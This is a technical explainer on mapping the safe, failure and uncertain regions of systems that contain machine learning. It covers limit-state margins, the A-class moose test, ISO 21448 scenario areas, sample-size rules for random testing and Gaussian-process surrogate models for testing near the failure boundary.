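# Mapping the safe and failure regions of AI-influenced systems, and testing near the failure boundary

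## Safe, failure and uncertain regions

An AI-influenced system is an engineered system, such as a ship, car, drone or process plant, in which machine learning informs or makes decisions that affect safety. The learned part may be small, such as a neural network that reads camera images for an otherwise conventional autopilot. Before such a system enters service, its engineers need to know under which conditions it stays safe, under which it fails, and how often it will encounter the failure conditions. They cannot test every combination of conditions. Even ten variables with ten settings each make ten billion combinations, which would take more than three hundred years to test at one second each. Engineers therefore test a small selection and use the results to divide the remaining conditions into a safe region, a failure region and a region where the outcome is still uncertain.

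*AI + Safety* (Agrell, Hafver and colleagues, 2018), a position paper for the Norwegian assurance company DNV, sets out this approach for AI-influenced systems. The approach uses older mathematics from structural reliability analysis, in which engineers calculate how likely a bridge or an offshore platform is to fail.

### From a list of variables to a failure probability

Mapping begins with a list of measurable variables, such as speed, visibility, wave height, sensor noise and distance to other traffic. A condition, x, consists of one value for each variable. The operational space is the set of all conditions and states that the system may meet in use. The margin g(x) is positive when the system is safe under condition x and zero or negative when it fails. Reliability engineers call g the limit-state function.

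Engineers can turn most safety requirements into a margin by subtraction. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) lists a minimum clearance from obstacles, a minimum lighting level and a time limit for the task among the guarantees that an autonomous robot may have to meet. If the robot must stay at least 0.5 m from every obstacle and comes no closer than 0.8 m in condition x, then g(x) = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 m. If it comes within 0.4 m, then g(x) = −0.1 m and it has failed. When a system has several requirements, engineers can use the smallest margin as g(x), so that missing any one requirement counts as failure.

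The failure region is the set of all conditions with g(x) ≤ 0. The failure boundary is the surface g(x) = 0, which separates failing from safe conditions. With two variables, the boundary is a curve that can be drawn on paper. The same definition applies with ten variables, although the boundary can no longer be drawn.

None of this yet tells anyone how often failure will occur. For that, engineers need the operating distribution, the probability distribution of the conditions that the system will meet in use. Writing f(x) for its density and X for a random condition that follows it, the failure probability is

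P(g(X) ≤ 0) = ∫ f(x) dx,

where the integral runs over the failure region. Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret (2021), in *Active learning for structural reliability*, start from this definition and point out a consequence that shapes the whole business of testing: the failure region depends only on the sign of g. Learning that a ship clears a rock by 400 m and not by 380 m leaves the failure probability where it was. The sign is in real doubt only where the margin is close to zero, so most of what a test can teach about failure lies near the boundary.

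### A boundary in practice: the moose test

In October 1997 the Swedish magazine *Teknikens Värld* rolled a new Mercedes-Benz A-class while swerving it around an imaginary moose and back into lane. Agrell and colleagues chose the car as their example of a boundary that a design team had missed. It contained no machine learning, but it is a good example because the boundary follows from elementary mechanics.

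A rigid car of mass m driving at speed v round a bend of radius r needs a sideways force of mv²/r. The tyres can supply at most μmg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g, in this example only, stands for gravity. The car therefore skids once v exceeds √(μgr). The same sideways force acts at the height h of the centre of mass and turns the car about its outer wheels with a torque of (mv²/r)h, while the weight holds it down with a torque of mgb, where b is half the width between the wheels. The car tips once v exceeds √(grb/h). It fails at the lower of these two speeds, so it tips before it skids when b/h is less than μ.

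The following values are illustrative, with r = 25 m and b = 0.75 m throughout.

| Height of centre of mass | Friction | Skidding speed | Tipping speed | What happens first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 m | 0.9 | 53 km/h | 61 km/h | skids |
| 0.90 m | 0.9 | 53 km/h | 51 km/h | tips |
| 0.90 m | 0.5 | 40 km/h | 51 km/h | skids |

Twenty-five centimetres of height turn a car that slides into a car that rolls over. Since g already stands for gravity here, call the margin M and let failure mean tipping:

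M(x) = b/h − min(v²/(gr), μ).

The term v²/(gr) is the sideways force needed to follow the bend, and μ is the most the tyres can supply, both as fractions of the car's weight. The smaller of the two is the force that acts. For the taller car, M falls to zero or below only when the speed is at least 51 km/h and the friction is at least 0.83, so the failure region is a corner of the speed–friction plane. Better grip, which most drivers would consider safer, can therefore make the car tip at high speed. An engineer who varies the speed with friction fixed at 0.7, and then varies the friction with speed fixed at 45 km/h, will never see the car tip.

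The boundary also depends on how the engineers define failure. If they count sliding off the bend as well as tipping over, the taller car fails at 40 km/h and above on the slippery road, even though the tipping margin shows no danger there at any speed.

A real car leans on its suspension, and a double lane change is not a steady bend. Agrell and colleagues acknowledge that their rigid car is a simplification, but say that the lowest tipping speed should have been fairly simple to check before anyone built the car. The test record suggests that this is a little optimistic. Automotive News Europe's *Autos must pass many moose tests* (1997) lists seventeen tests of the A-class from that autumn, with three rollovers, four runs on two wheels and ten passes. Mercedes-Benz had relied on the ISO 3888 lane change, which leaves the driver 30 m to react, whereas the Nordic members of the Car of the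 Year jury allowed 10 m. *Teknikens Värld* started at 60 km/h and raised the speed in steps. Most cars reached their limit at 70 to 75 km/h, but the A-class rolled at 60. A Norwegian motoring editor recalled that the Mercedes technicians got through without trouble because they steered very smoothly. Course layout, steering input and tyres all affected the outcome, so a map of speed and friction alone would have placed passes and rollovers at the same point.

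Agrell and colleagues cite a press estimate that the delay caused by this omission cost about DM 300 million, or 12 per cent on top of the original development cost. Mercedes-Benz redesigned the chassis and suspension and added electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to keep a car on course. According to Mercedes-Benz's *Car Safety*, the company made the system standard on the A-class from February 1998 and retrofitted the 18,000 cars it had already delivered.

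### Conditions designed for, conditions met and conditions that cause failure

Agrell and colleagues drew the general case as a Venn diagram. The left half holds the design conditions, which are those within the designer's stated limits, and the right half holds all other conditions. A blue ellipse contains all the conditions the system can enter during its operational life, and a red ellipse contains all the conditions that would make it fail. The risk lies where the two ellipses overlap, shown in dark red, because a failure condition that the system never enters harms nobody. For example, few customers would complain that a car cannot take its tightest turn at its top speed.

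The blue ellipse lies mostly in the left half but extends into the right, partly because designers leave out conditions they did not foresee or judged too improbable, and some of these occur anyway. The way designers write their limits also contributes. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, observe that a statement of operating conditions can only approximate the real ones. They write that the range of a single variable is often evident, but the way variables depend on each other, as in weather, can be almost impossible to state beforehand. A ship designer may set one limit for wind and another for current and still overlook the short, steep waves that arise when the wind blows against the current. Hodge and colleagues add that engineers may not know the operating environment at all when they design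 a system for open surroundings.

The remedy for a failure depends on whether it happens inside or outside the system's design conditions. A system that fails inside them, such as a family car that rolls over at 60 km/h, does not do what its designer promised, and the remedy is to change it. If a system fails outside them, it was operating in conditions nobody claimed it could handle. The owner can then either change the system or keep it out of those conditions with a weather limit or a geographical boundary.

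The picture omits how probability is distributed within the ellipse and how severe a failure would be. An ellipse has a hard edge and an even colour, but an operating distribution thins out gradually and may put nearly all of its probability in one small patch, so the area of the overlap does not indicate the failure probability. Agrell and colleagues accept an overlap only if the system is sufficiently unlikely to enter it or the consequence is acceptable, and the sign of a margin does not indicate how serious the consequence would be. *When and How Severely* (2026) examines how much sensor noise a driving planner can tolerate. The planner is based on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns images and instructions into driving actions. A single noise cap for all situations proved overly conservative in four of six driving scenarios, because the failure boundary lies at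 different noise levels in different scenarios. The paper also grades failures into six bands of severity, because two disturbances with the same average error in the planned path can carry different risk if one produces mostly mild failures and the other mostly grave ones.

Agrell and colleagues recommend putting some effort into exploring the whole operational space and most of it into finding the failure boundary. Their diagram marks tests with stars, a few scattered far from the red ellipse and many more close to its edge, on it or just inside. They regard tests deep inside the failure region as wasteful and potentially dangerous, and tests where the system is clearly safe as wasteful from a safety point of view. They also recommend exploring the space first and ruling out implausible conditions afterwards. An engineer who begins by listing the critical scenarios relies on experience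 and alertness to think of them, and the A-class shows that this can fail.

Engineers need some idea of where the failure boundary is before they can test near it, so they test in rounds. After each round, they fit a surrogate model, a fast approximation of the system's response, and use its estimate of the boundary to place the next tests.

### Chance and ignorance

A map of the safe and failure regions is subject to two kinds of uncertainty, which need different remedies. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation in the conditions themselves, such as the next wave, the next gust or the next driver's speed. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of where the boundary between the regions lies. The uncertain region is the set of conditions that the tests so far cannot assign to the safe or the failure region with the required confidence. It comes entirely from epistemic uncertainty and shrinks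 as testing proceeds.

Suppose the engineers of the taller car from the table do not have the formula and can only test the car on the dry bend. It stays upright at 45 km/h and tips at 60 km/h. If a car that tips at one speed also tips at every higher speed, the boundary must lie between these two speeds, and this 15 km/h range is the uncertain region. The engineers test the middle, 52.5 km/h, and the car tips. It then stays upright at 48.75 km/h and at 50.6 km/h. These three tests have cut the uncertain region to less than 2 km/h.

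Suppose drivers take this bend at speeds that follow a normal distribution with a mean of 40 km/h and a standard deviation of 5 km/h. Before the three tests, the failure probability could have been anywhere from 0.003 per cent, with the boundary at 60 km/h, to 16 per cent, with the boundary at 45 km/h. The tests narrow this range to between 0.6 and 1.7 per cent. More tests would narrow it to about 1.1 per cent, after which further testing would gain nothing. The remaining 1.1 per cent comes from chance variation in drivers' speeds, and only a change to the car or the traffic will lower it.

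The example assumes that the same speed always gives the same outcome and that only one variable matters. When outcomes vary from run to run, as they did among the A-class testers, a single pass is weak evidence of safety, so the definition of the uncertain region refers to a required confidence.

The operating distribution can also be poorly known. If the mean speed on the bend is actually 42 km/h, not the assumed 40 km/h, the failure probability is 2.9 per cent instead of 1.1 per cent, although the boundary has not moved. Finding this error requires measuring the traffic, not testing the car. Reliability analysts often include this kind of uncertainty in the distribution itself. Moustapha and colleagues let the distribution of X cover both natural variability, such as changing loads, and incomplete knowledge, such as the unmeasured condition of an existing structure. This is sensible for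 calculating a failure probability, but it hides which part of the uncertainty more information could reduce.

A map in terms of g(x) also leaves out time. A system may not have failed yet but be unable to avoid failure, as when a ship is still afloat but too close to the rocks to stop in time. Engineers need additional tools to find such states.

### The four scenario areas of ISO 21448

Car makers already sort conditions in a similar way. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) deals with hazards that arise even though nothing in the car has broken, for example because a camera misreads a scene or the specification left out a case. It places every relevant scenario in one of four areas: known and not hazardous (area 1), known and hazardous (area 2), unknown and hazardous (area 3), or unknown and not hazardous (area 4).

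Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) summarise the standard's requirements in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*. Engineers evaluate the risk in area 2 and reduce it to an acceptable level by modifying the function, and they reduce the probability of area 3 through a suitable verification and validation strategy. The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, which also depends on how probable and harmful they are. The same caution applies to the ellipses in DNV's diagram.

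The uncertain region and areas 3 and 4 involve different gaps in knowledge. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) distinguishes known from unknown scenarios by whether there is prior knowledge that they will occur in operation. The uncertain region contains conditions whose outcome has not been established. A dry bend at 51 km/h is a familiar scenario, but the three tests above do not yet show whether the taller car will survive it. Conversely, a scenario may be unknown because it involves something that no one listed as a variable. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of plates of ice on the roof of a truck ahead, which an automated car can observe only poorly and for which it fails to adjust its distance. If ice on trucks is not among the variables, no point in the operational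 space represents it, and the map may show the speed and distance at which the ice falls as safe, with no uncertainty.

The hazardous side is also defined less precisely in ISO 21448. A margin requires engineers to specify a number and a threshold, but the standard refers to "hazardous behaviour". Putze and colleagues found that neither this standard nor its companion on component faults defines the term, although the definitions of hazard and triggering condition both depend on it. They propose fixing this chain of definitions by starting from harm and working back. The standard's unit of analysis is also larger, since a scenario is a sequence of scenes over time, whereas x is a single list of values. Engineers can connect the two by describing a scenario through parameters, such as the speed of an overtaking car and the gap at which it cuts in, and then testing over those parameters. Hodge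 and colleagues make the link explicit by using area 2 for boundary tests that pinpoint where a system passes from failing to safe, and area 3 for the search for situations that its engineers have not tested.

Each scheme has something the other lacks. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard offers no method for determining how many hazardous scenarios there are or how probable they are, and instead suggests sixteen ways of evaluating the residual risk. A margin combined with an operating distribution does give such a number, but only for the variables on the list. The standard requires engineers to look for what is missing from the list, but *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) objects that the standard presumes engineers can develop a complete enough specification before deployment.

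## Why a few tests far from failure are enough, and when they are not

The most direct way to estimate a failure probability is plain Monte Carlo testing, which requires no map. Engineers draw conditions at random from the operating distribution, run the system in each one and count the failures. The method assumes nothing about the margin, and the number of runs required does not depend on the number of variables. However, it takes many runs when failures are rare.

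### The cost of random testing

Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. Among N runs, the expected number of failures is Np, with a standard deviation of √(Np(1−p)). Dividing the standard deviation by the expected number gives the relative error of the estimate, δ:

δ = √((1−p)/(Np)), so N = (1−p)/(pδ²).

For a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ and a relative error of 10 per cent, N is about a million runs. Roughly 100 of them fail and the rest pass. At ten seconds per simulation, one computer would need 116 days.

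Even then, the estimate lies within 10 per cent of the true value only about two times in three, because δ is a single standard deviation. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026), a report on testing machine-learning systems, uses the stricter formula n ≥ (z/d)²p̂, where p̂ is the estimated failure probability, d is the largest deviation the engineers will accept, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. If d is a tenth of p̂, the required number of runs rises from one million to 3.8 million.

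Often engineers only need to show that p lies below some limit. The chance of n passes in a row is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1−p) ≈ 3/p,

since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1−p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. About 3/p tests without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure probability is no higher than p. For a limit of 10⁻⁴, that means 30,000 tests.

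The rule often rejects good systems. A system that fails with probability 5 × 10⁻⁵, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a failure. Wiesbrock gives a second formula for a developer who expects the system's failure probability to be half the limit and wants to control both the risk of rejecting a good system and the risk of accepting a bad one. Holding both risks to 5 per cent, with the same limit of 10⁻⁴, requires about 315,000 tests.

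### Ten years of counting miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock worked out what this means for self-driving cars. They treated each mile as a test and used American crash figures for 2013 as the human benchmark. The times in the table assume 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, a larger fleet than any they knew of.

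| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
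| Rate 20% better than the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

They concluded that test-driving alone could not show, before the cars went on sale, that they were safe in terms of deaths and injuries. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since reported 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, which is more than every figure in the injury and crash columns but less than every figure in the column for deaths. It reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is Waymo's own comparison, but the American car insurers' research institute has also found a large difference. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the institute counted 1.28 crashes per million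 miles against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, even with more than 4,000 cars adding some 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, it would reach 8.8 billion miles in another 43 years.

The zero-failure figure of 275 million miles no longer applies either. The news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after being hit by another car. If that death counts regardless of fault, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate, but Waymo has kept changing its software and adding cities. Waymo advises against using a national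 average as the benchmark because crash rates differ from place to place.

A stricter target requires even more miles. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses the same zero-failure formula to calculate that it would take 844 million miles to show a failure rate half that of human drivers (a safety factor of two).

### How much one test can clear

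Engineers who test at random use only whether the system failed in each run, but the size of the margin contains more information. A map needs only the sign of g at each condition, and a large margin at one condition can determine the sign at many others if the margin cannot change too quickly between them.

Suppose that g cannot change faster than L per unit of distance, so that for any two conditions x and y

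|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖.

Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. If a test at x gives a margin m, then g(y) is at least m − L‖x − y‖. This bound is positive whenever y is closer to x than m/L, so one test shows that every condition within that distance is safe.

For example, the tipping margin of the taller car in the moose test is proportional to the weight still resting on its inner wheels, which engineers can measure without tipping the car. Suppose they know from the mechanics that the margin falls by at most 0.038 per km/h, up to 60 km/h. They start at a harmless speed on the dry bend, use the measured margin to calculate the range of higher speeds that must also be safe, and run the next test at the top of that range.

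| Test speed | Measured margin | Cleared up to |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.71 | 38.6 km/h |
| 38.6 km/h | 0.36 | 48.2 km/h |
| 48.2 km/h | 0.10 | 50.9 km/h |

The car tips at about 51.5 km/h, so three tests have cleared almost the whole safe range. The earlier search by trial, which recorded only whether the car stayed upright, took five tests and tipped the car twice. The steps shrink from 19 km/h to 10 and then to less than 3 as the tests approach the boundary.

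Suppose, for example, that the true slope is L/2, half the engineers' bound. The margin at distance d from the boundary is then Ld/2, so a test there clears everything within d/2 of it, or from d/2 to 3d/2 from the boundary. Each test therefore covers a threefold range of distances, and five tests can cover a 243-fold range (3⁵ = 243), more than enough for the hundredfold range from 0.1 to 10.

An evenly spaced grid must use the same fine spacing everywhere that it needs near the boundary. A test that clears the point at distance 0.1 can be at most 0.2 from the boundary, where it clears a stretch 0.2 wide. With tests 0.2 apart, the grid needs about 50 to reach a distance of 10. (With a lucky placement 25 would be enough, and about 75 would work for any placement.) Starting from 0.01 instead of 0.1 takes two more tests with the first method and ten times as many with the grid.

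Five tests are enough if the engineers know where the boundary is and can place each test perfectly. If they instead start at distance 10 and feel their way inwards as they did with the car, halving the remaining distance with each test, they need seven.

### More than one variable

With several variables, engineers have to define distance, because a km/h and a unit of friction are not comparable. They can rescale the variables or give each one its own slope bound. A passing test then rules out failure in a ball, or a similar shape, around the tested point, instead of in an interval as with one variable.

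To count the tests, we can divide the safe region into layers, each at some distance d from the boundary and about d thick. A layer's volume is roughly the boundary's area times d. Each test covers a ball of radius d/2, whose volume is proportional to dⁿ, where n is the number of variables, so the number of tests per layer is proportional to d/dⁿ = 1/dⁿ⁻¹. With one variable, every layer needs the same number of tests. Halving the distance doubles that number with two variables and quadruples it with three, so about three quarters of the tests in a three-variable space lie in the layer nearest the boundary. Agrell and colleagues recommend this concentration of tests near the boundary, and the slope bound explains it quantitatively.

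By the same count, the argument helps little when there are many variables, because thinning out the tests away from the boundary saves only roughly one dimension. Ten variables with ten settings each have ten billion combinations, and thinning would reduce these to something like a billion, which is still far too many. Even the region far from failure then needs many tests. In ten dimensions, the largest ball that fits inside a box fills only 0.25 per cent of it, so clearing the box with balls of that size takes at least 400 tests.

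In practice, many variables hardly affect the margin and have small slope bounds, so they add few tests. Engineers also use statistical predictions in place of a known L, which gives up the guarantee. Random testing avoids the problem because the number of tests it needs does not depend on the number of variables.

### When the slope bound fails

Engineers rarely know L. They can estimate it from the tests they have already run, but the steepest slope between tested points is usually below the true maximum and never above it. In the car example, the margin fell by 0.34 between 20 and 38.6 km/h, or 0.018 per km/h. Engineers who took this as their bound would conclude from the test at 38.6 km/h that the car was safe up to 58 km/h, but it would tip well below that speed. Doubling the estimate as a precaution halves the distance each test covers, which multiplies the number of tests by about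 2ⁿ for n variables, or roughly a thousand for ten.

Other methods that let one test represent its neighbours need a similar assumption. Wiesbrock proposes dividing the operational space into ever finer classes until the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere within a class. He admits that engineers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources, and recommends making the classes as fine as is practical.

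For a learned component, a finite L may not exist. For example, suppose a neural network detects obstacles for a car's planner. In light fog, the network detects a stopped truck and the car brakes, leaving a margin of several metres. In slightly thicker fog, the network misses the truck and the car hits it. The margin jumps from clearly positive to negative with no near miss at any fog density, so a test just before the jump gives no warning. Wiesbrock mentions a well-known image classifier that mistook a panda for a gibbon, and says research suggests such counterexamples can always be found. How often learned components behave this irregularly has to be measured. A large margin is good evidence about neighbouring conditions when physics determines the margin, but much weaker evidence when a classifier does.

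Sparse testing can also miss an isolated pocket of failure, a small failing region surrounded by safe conditions. No pocket can lie inside a cleared ball if L is correct. But if L is too low or does not exist, a pocket can lie anywhere between the tests, and engineers who saw large margins all around it would have no reason to look there. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* warns of such pockets in operating ranges that engineers have calculated to be safe. These calculations often use simplified models, while the real system has imperfect sensors and meets disturbances that the models leave out.

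### Keeping part of the budget for the whole space

The usual response is to run some tests across the whole operational space, including regions that look safe. If a failure pocket has probability π under the operating distribution, n tests drawn at random from that distribution will all miss it with probability (1−π)ⁿ. For a pocket of probability 0.001 and 1,000 tests, that is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

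| Exploratory tests | Misses a pocket of probability 0.01 | Misses one of 0.001 | Misses one of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5% | 74% | 97% |
| 1,000 | less than 0.01% | 37% | 90% |
| 3,000 | practically never | 5% | 74% |

The 5 per cent entries again come from the rule of three. After n exploratory tests with no failure outside the mapped failure region, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the pockets they have missed have a combined probability of at most about 3/n. With 1,000 tests, this bound is 0.003. If the system may fail at most once in 10,000 uses, they would need 30,000 exploratory tests to show by this means alone that the missed pockets stay within that limit. A map reduces the number of tests needed only to the extent that engineers have reason, from physics or a well-supported model, to believe that the conditions between their tests behave like the tested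 ones. Without such a reason, they need as many tests as random testing would.

The placement of exploratory tests matters as well as their number. Engineers like to start from a familiar baseline and vary one factor at a time. Agrell and colleagues show how this can mislead on a curved response surface with two variables. Fifteen tests arranged in rows happened to give almost the same response along each row, so the model fitted to them was smooth but wrong. A model fitted to a randomised arrangement of tests reproduced the surface far better. The problem grows with the number of variables, because single-factor tests around a central baseline all lie inside the largest ball that fits in the box of possible inputs, and in ten dimensions that ball fills only 0.25 per cent of the box.

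Random draws from the operating distribution give the 3/n limit, but they seldom reach the extremes. Tests spread evenly over the whole space do, and would be more likely to find a corner such as high speed combined with high grip, but their results do not translate directly into a probability. Wiesbrock illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 per cent, and one with the proportions reversed measures 86 per cent. For the actual mix of cats and dogs in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7 per cent. Engineers likewise have to weight each test result by how often its condition occurs in operation, because a 50 per cent failure rate among tests near a failure boundary does not mean that the system's failure probability is 50 per cent.

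By the same reasoning, engineers should concentrate boundary tests on the parts of the boundary that the system is reasonably likely to reach. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) describes the extreme case of a campaign of dangerous scenarios that uncovers only "5,000-year bugs", faults that would appear about once in 5,000 years. Fixing many of them might improve safety less than fixing a few "5-year bugs" found in ordinary driving.

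The right share of exploratory tests depends on how much the engineers trust their model of the system. For this reason, DNV draws an adjustable share of its tests from the ordinary operating distribution. Some rules for choosing the next test set the share automatically.

### Tests deep inside the failure region

The slope bound also applies on the failing side. If a test gives g(x) = −m, every condition within m/L of x also fails. The boundary is therefore at least that far away, but the test does not determine its direction or how much farther it is. If the engineers already expected failure everywhere within that distance, their map stays the same.

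In information theory, if engineers believe that a test will fail with probability q, they can expect to learn −q log₂ q − (1−q) log₂(1−q) bits from its result. This is 1 bit when q is 50 per cent but only 0.08 bits when q is 1 or 99 per cent, so a single test deep in the safe or failure region contributes little information. A test deep in the failure region may also wreck the equipment or injure someone.

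In many systems, the margin also stops changing once failure has occurred. A robot that must stay 0.5 m from every obstacle has a margin of −0.5 m whenever it touches one, whether it brushes a wall at walking pace or hits it at full speed. Engineers can then tell from the margin that a test failed, but not how far inside the failure region it was.

Some tests inside the failure region are still worth running. Engineers need at least one failure to know that the region exists, and an occasional test can reveal safe conditions in an area they had marked as failing throughout. They also need such tests to learn how severe a failure would be, which is why car makers crash cars into barriers at speeds certain to destroy them.

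## Predicting untested conditions with a surrogate model

A slope bound guarantees that conditions close to a passing test are safe, but engineers rarely have one. They usually fit a surrogate model to the tests they have run and use it to predict the margin for untested conditions. According to Agrell and colleagues, a detailed physical simulation can take days for a single condition. A surrogate takes a fraction of a second, so engineers can map millions of conditions with it.

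Almost any machine-learning method can produce a surrogate. Agrell and colleagues, following the statistician Anthony O'Hagan, want one that reproduces every test result exactly and gives an uncertainty with each prediction at untested conditions. They call such a surrogate an emulator.

The uncertainty matters because two conditions with the same predicted margin can have very different chances of failure. Suppose a surrogate model predicts a margin of 0.3 m at both. At a condition surrounded by tests, the standard deviation might be 0.1 m, which gives a 0.1 per cent chance of failure. At a condition far from every test, it might be 1 m, which gives a 38 per cent chance. If the surrogate reported only the margin, both conditions would appear equally safe.

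Fitting the surrogate exactly to the test results makes sense for a simulator that gives the same result every time the same test is run. In physical tests like those of the A-class, the car could pass or roll over at the same speed, so the surrogate should fit the results only approximately.

### How a Gaussian process predicts

The most common emulator is a Gaussian process, which specialists in geostatistics call kriging. It treats the unknown margin as a random function. Before any test, the margins at any group of conditions follow a joint normal distribution, and each result narrows that distribution. Engineers have to choose a prior mean m(x), usually zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the margins at two conditions. After n tests, the predicted mean and variance at an untested condition x are

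μ(x) = m(x) + k(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ k(x).

Here y is the vector of the n test results and m is the vector of their prior means. The vector k(x) holds the covariances between x and each tested condition, K is the n × n matrix of covariances among the tested conditions, I is the identity matrix and τ² is the variance of the test noise. The posterior mean at x is the prior mean plus a weighted sum of the differences between the results and their prior means. The posterior variance is the prior variance minus the amount by which the tests reduce it.

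For a noise-free simulator, τ² could be zero. Agrell (2019), in *Gaussian Processes with Linear Operator Inequality Constraints*, sets it to one millionth because tests close together can otherwise make the matrix too unstable to invert.

A widely used kernel is the squared exponential,

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−r²/2), with r² = Σ ((xᵢ − xᵢ′)/ℓᵢ)²,

where s is the prior standard deviation of the margin and ℓᵢ is the length scale of variable i. The length scale sets how quickly the margin can change. Two conditions one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, which drops to 0.14 at two length scales and 0.01 at three. Since each variable has its own length scale, speeds in km/h and friction coefficients can enter the same distance.

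The kernel also assumes that the margin is very smooth and varies in the same way throughout the operational space. Engineers who doubt the smoothness can choose a rougher kernel from the Matérn family. Agrell uses one whose functions can be differentiated only twice. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses an even rougher kernel, in which the correlation falls as exp(−distance/ℓ), so neighbouring conditions can differ more.

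### One prediction, worked through

Take a single variable, a prior mean of zero, a prior standard deviation of 1, a squared exponential kernel and a length scale of 1. One noise-free test at x = 0 gives a margin of 2. The equations reduce to

μ(x) = 2 exp(−x²/2) and σ(x) = √(1 − exp(−x²)),

and the chance of failure is the probability that a normal variable with this mean and standard deviation is zero or less.

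| Condition x | Predicted margin | Standard deviation | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.76 | 0.47 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.80 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 39% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 49% |

At x = 3 the prediction has almost returned to the prior, with a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a 50 per cent chance of failure. The 50 per cent reflects a lack of data near that point, not evidence that half of such systems fail there.

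If the test had a noise variance of 0.25, the predicted margin at the tested condition would be 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.45. A second test at the same condition would then be worth running, whereas without noise it would add no information.

The table also shows that the predicted chance of failure at x = 1 depends heavily on the length scale, even though the test and its result are the same in all three cases. With a length scale of 2, x = 1 is half a length scale from the test, and its chance of failure drops from 6 to 0.01 per cent. With a length scale of 0.5, it is two length scales away, and the chance rises to 39 per cent.

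### From predictions to a map

Engineers turn the predictions into regions by choosing a multiplier κ and classifying each condition as

- safe if μ(x) − κσ(x) > 0,
- failing if μ(x) + κσ(x) < 0,
- uncertain otherwise.

*Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (Betti, Chatzi and Tiso, 2026) describes how algorithms apply such an interval to a dense grid of conditions. One of these algorithms, straddle, sets κ to 1.96, the usual value for a 95 per cent interval.

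Suppose a second test in the worked example, at x = 3, gives a margin of −2. With κ = 1.96, the map classifies x from 0 to 0.78 as safe, from 0.78 to 2.22 as uncertain, and from 2.22 to 3 as failing. The predicted boundary lies halfway, at 1.5, but the two tests are weak evidence for it because the standard deviation there is still 0.89.

The multiplier sets how much evidence a condition needs before it leaves the uncertain region. The next table again uses the single test with a margin of 2.

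| κ | Chance of failure at the edge of the safe region | Distance the test clears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1.27 |
| 1.96 | 2.5% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.61 |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 0.50 |

In general, a single test with margin m clears a distance of

d = ℓ √ln(1 + m²/(κ²s²)).

For small margins this is close to mℓ/(κs), the distance m/L that a slope bound L = κs/ℓ would clear. Near the boundary, a Gaussian process therefore behaves much like a slope bound, with each test clearing less distance as the margin shrinks, although the bound is now statistical. Tests with large margins also clear less distance than a slope bound would allow, because the prediction returns to the prior mean. Doubling the margin from 2 to 4 extends the cleared distance only from 0.84 to 1.28.

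The right κ depends on what the map is for. At κ = 1.96, a condition at the edge of the safe region has a 2.5 per cent chance of failing, which is 250 times a limit of 10⁻⁴. Most safe conditions lie well inside the edge and are far less likely to fail, but operators may choose to work close to it, where performance is often best. Engineers can use a larger κ for the safe label than for the failing one, since marking a failing condition as safe is usually the worse mistake. κ applies to one condition at a time, so the chance that at least one condition on the map has the wrong label is higher.

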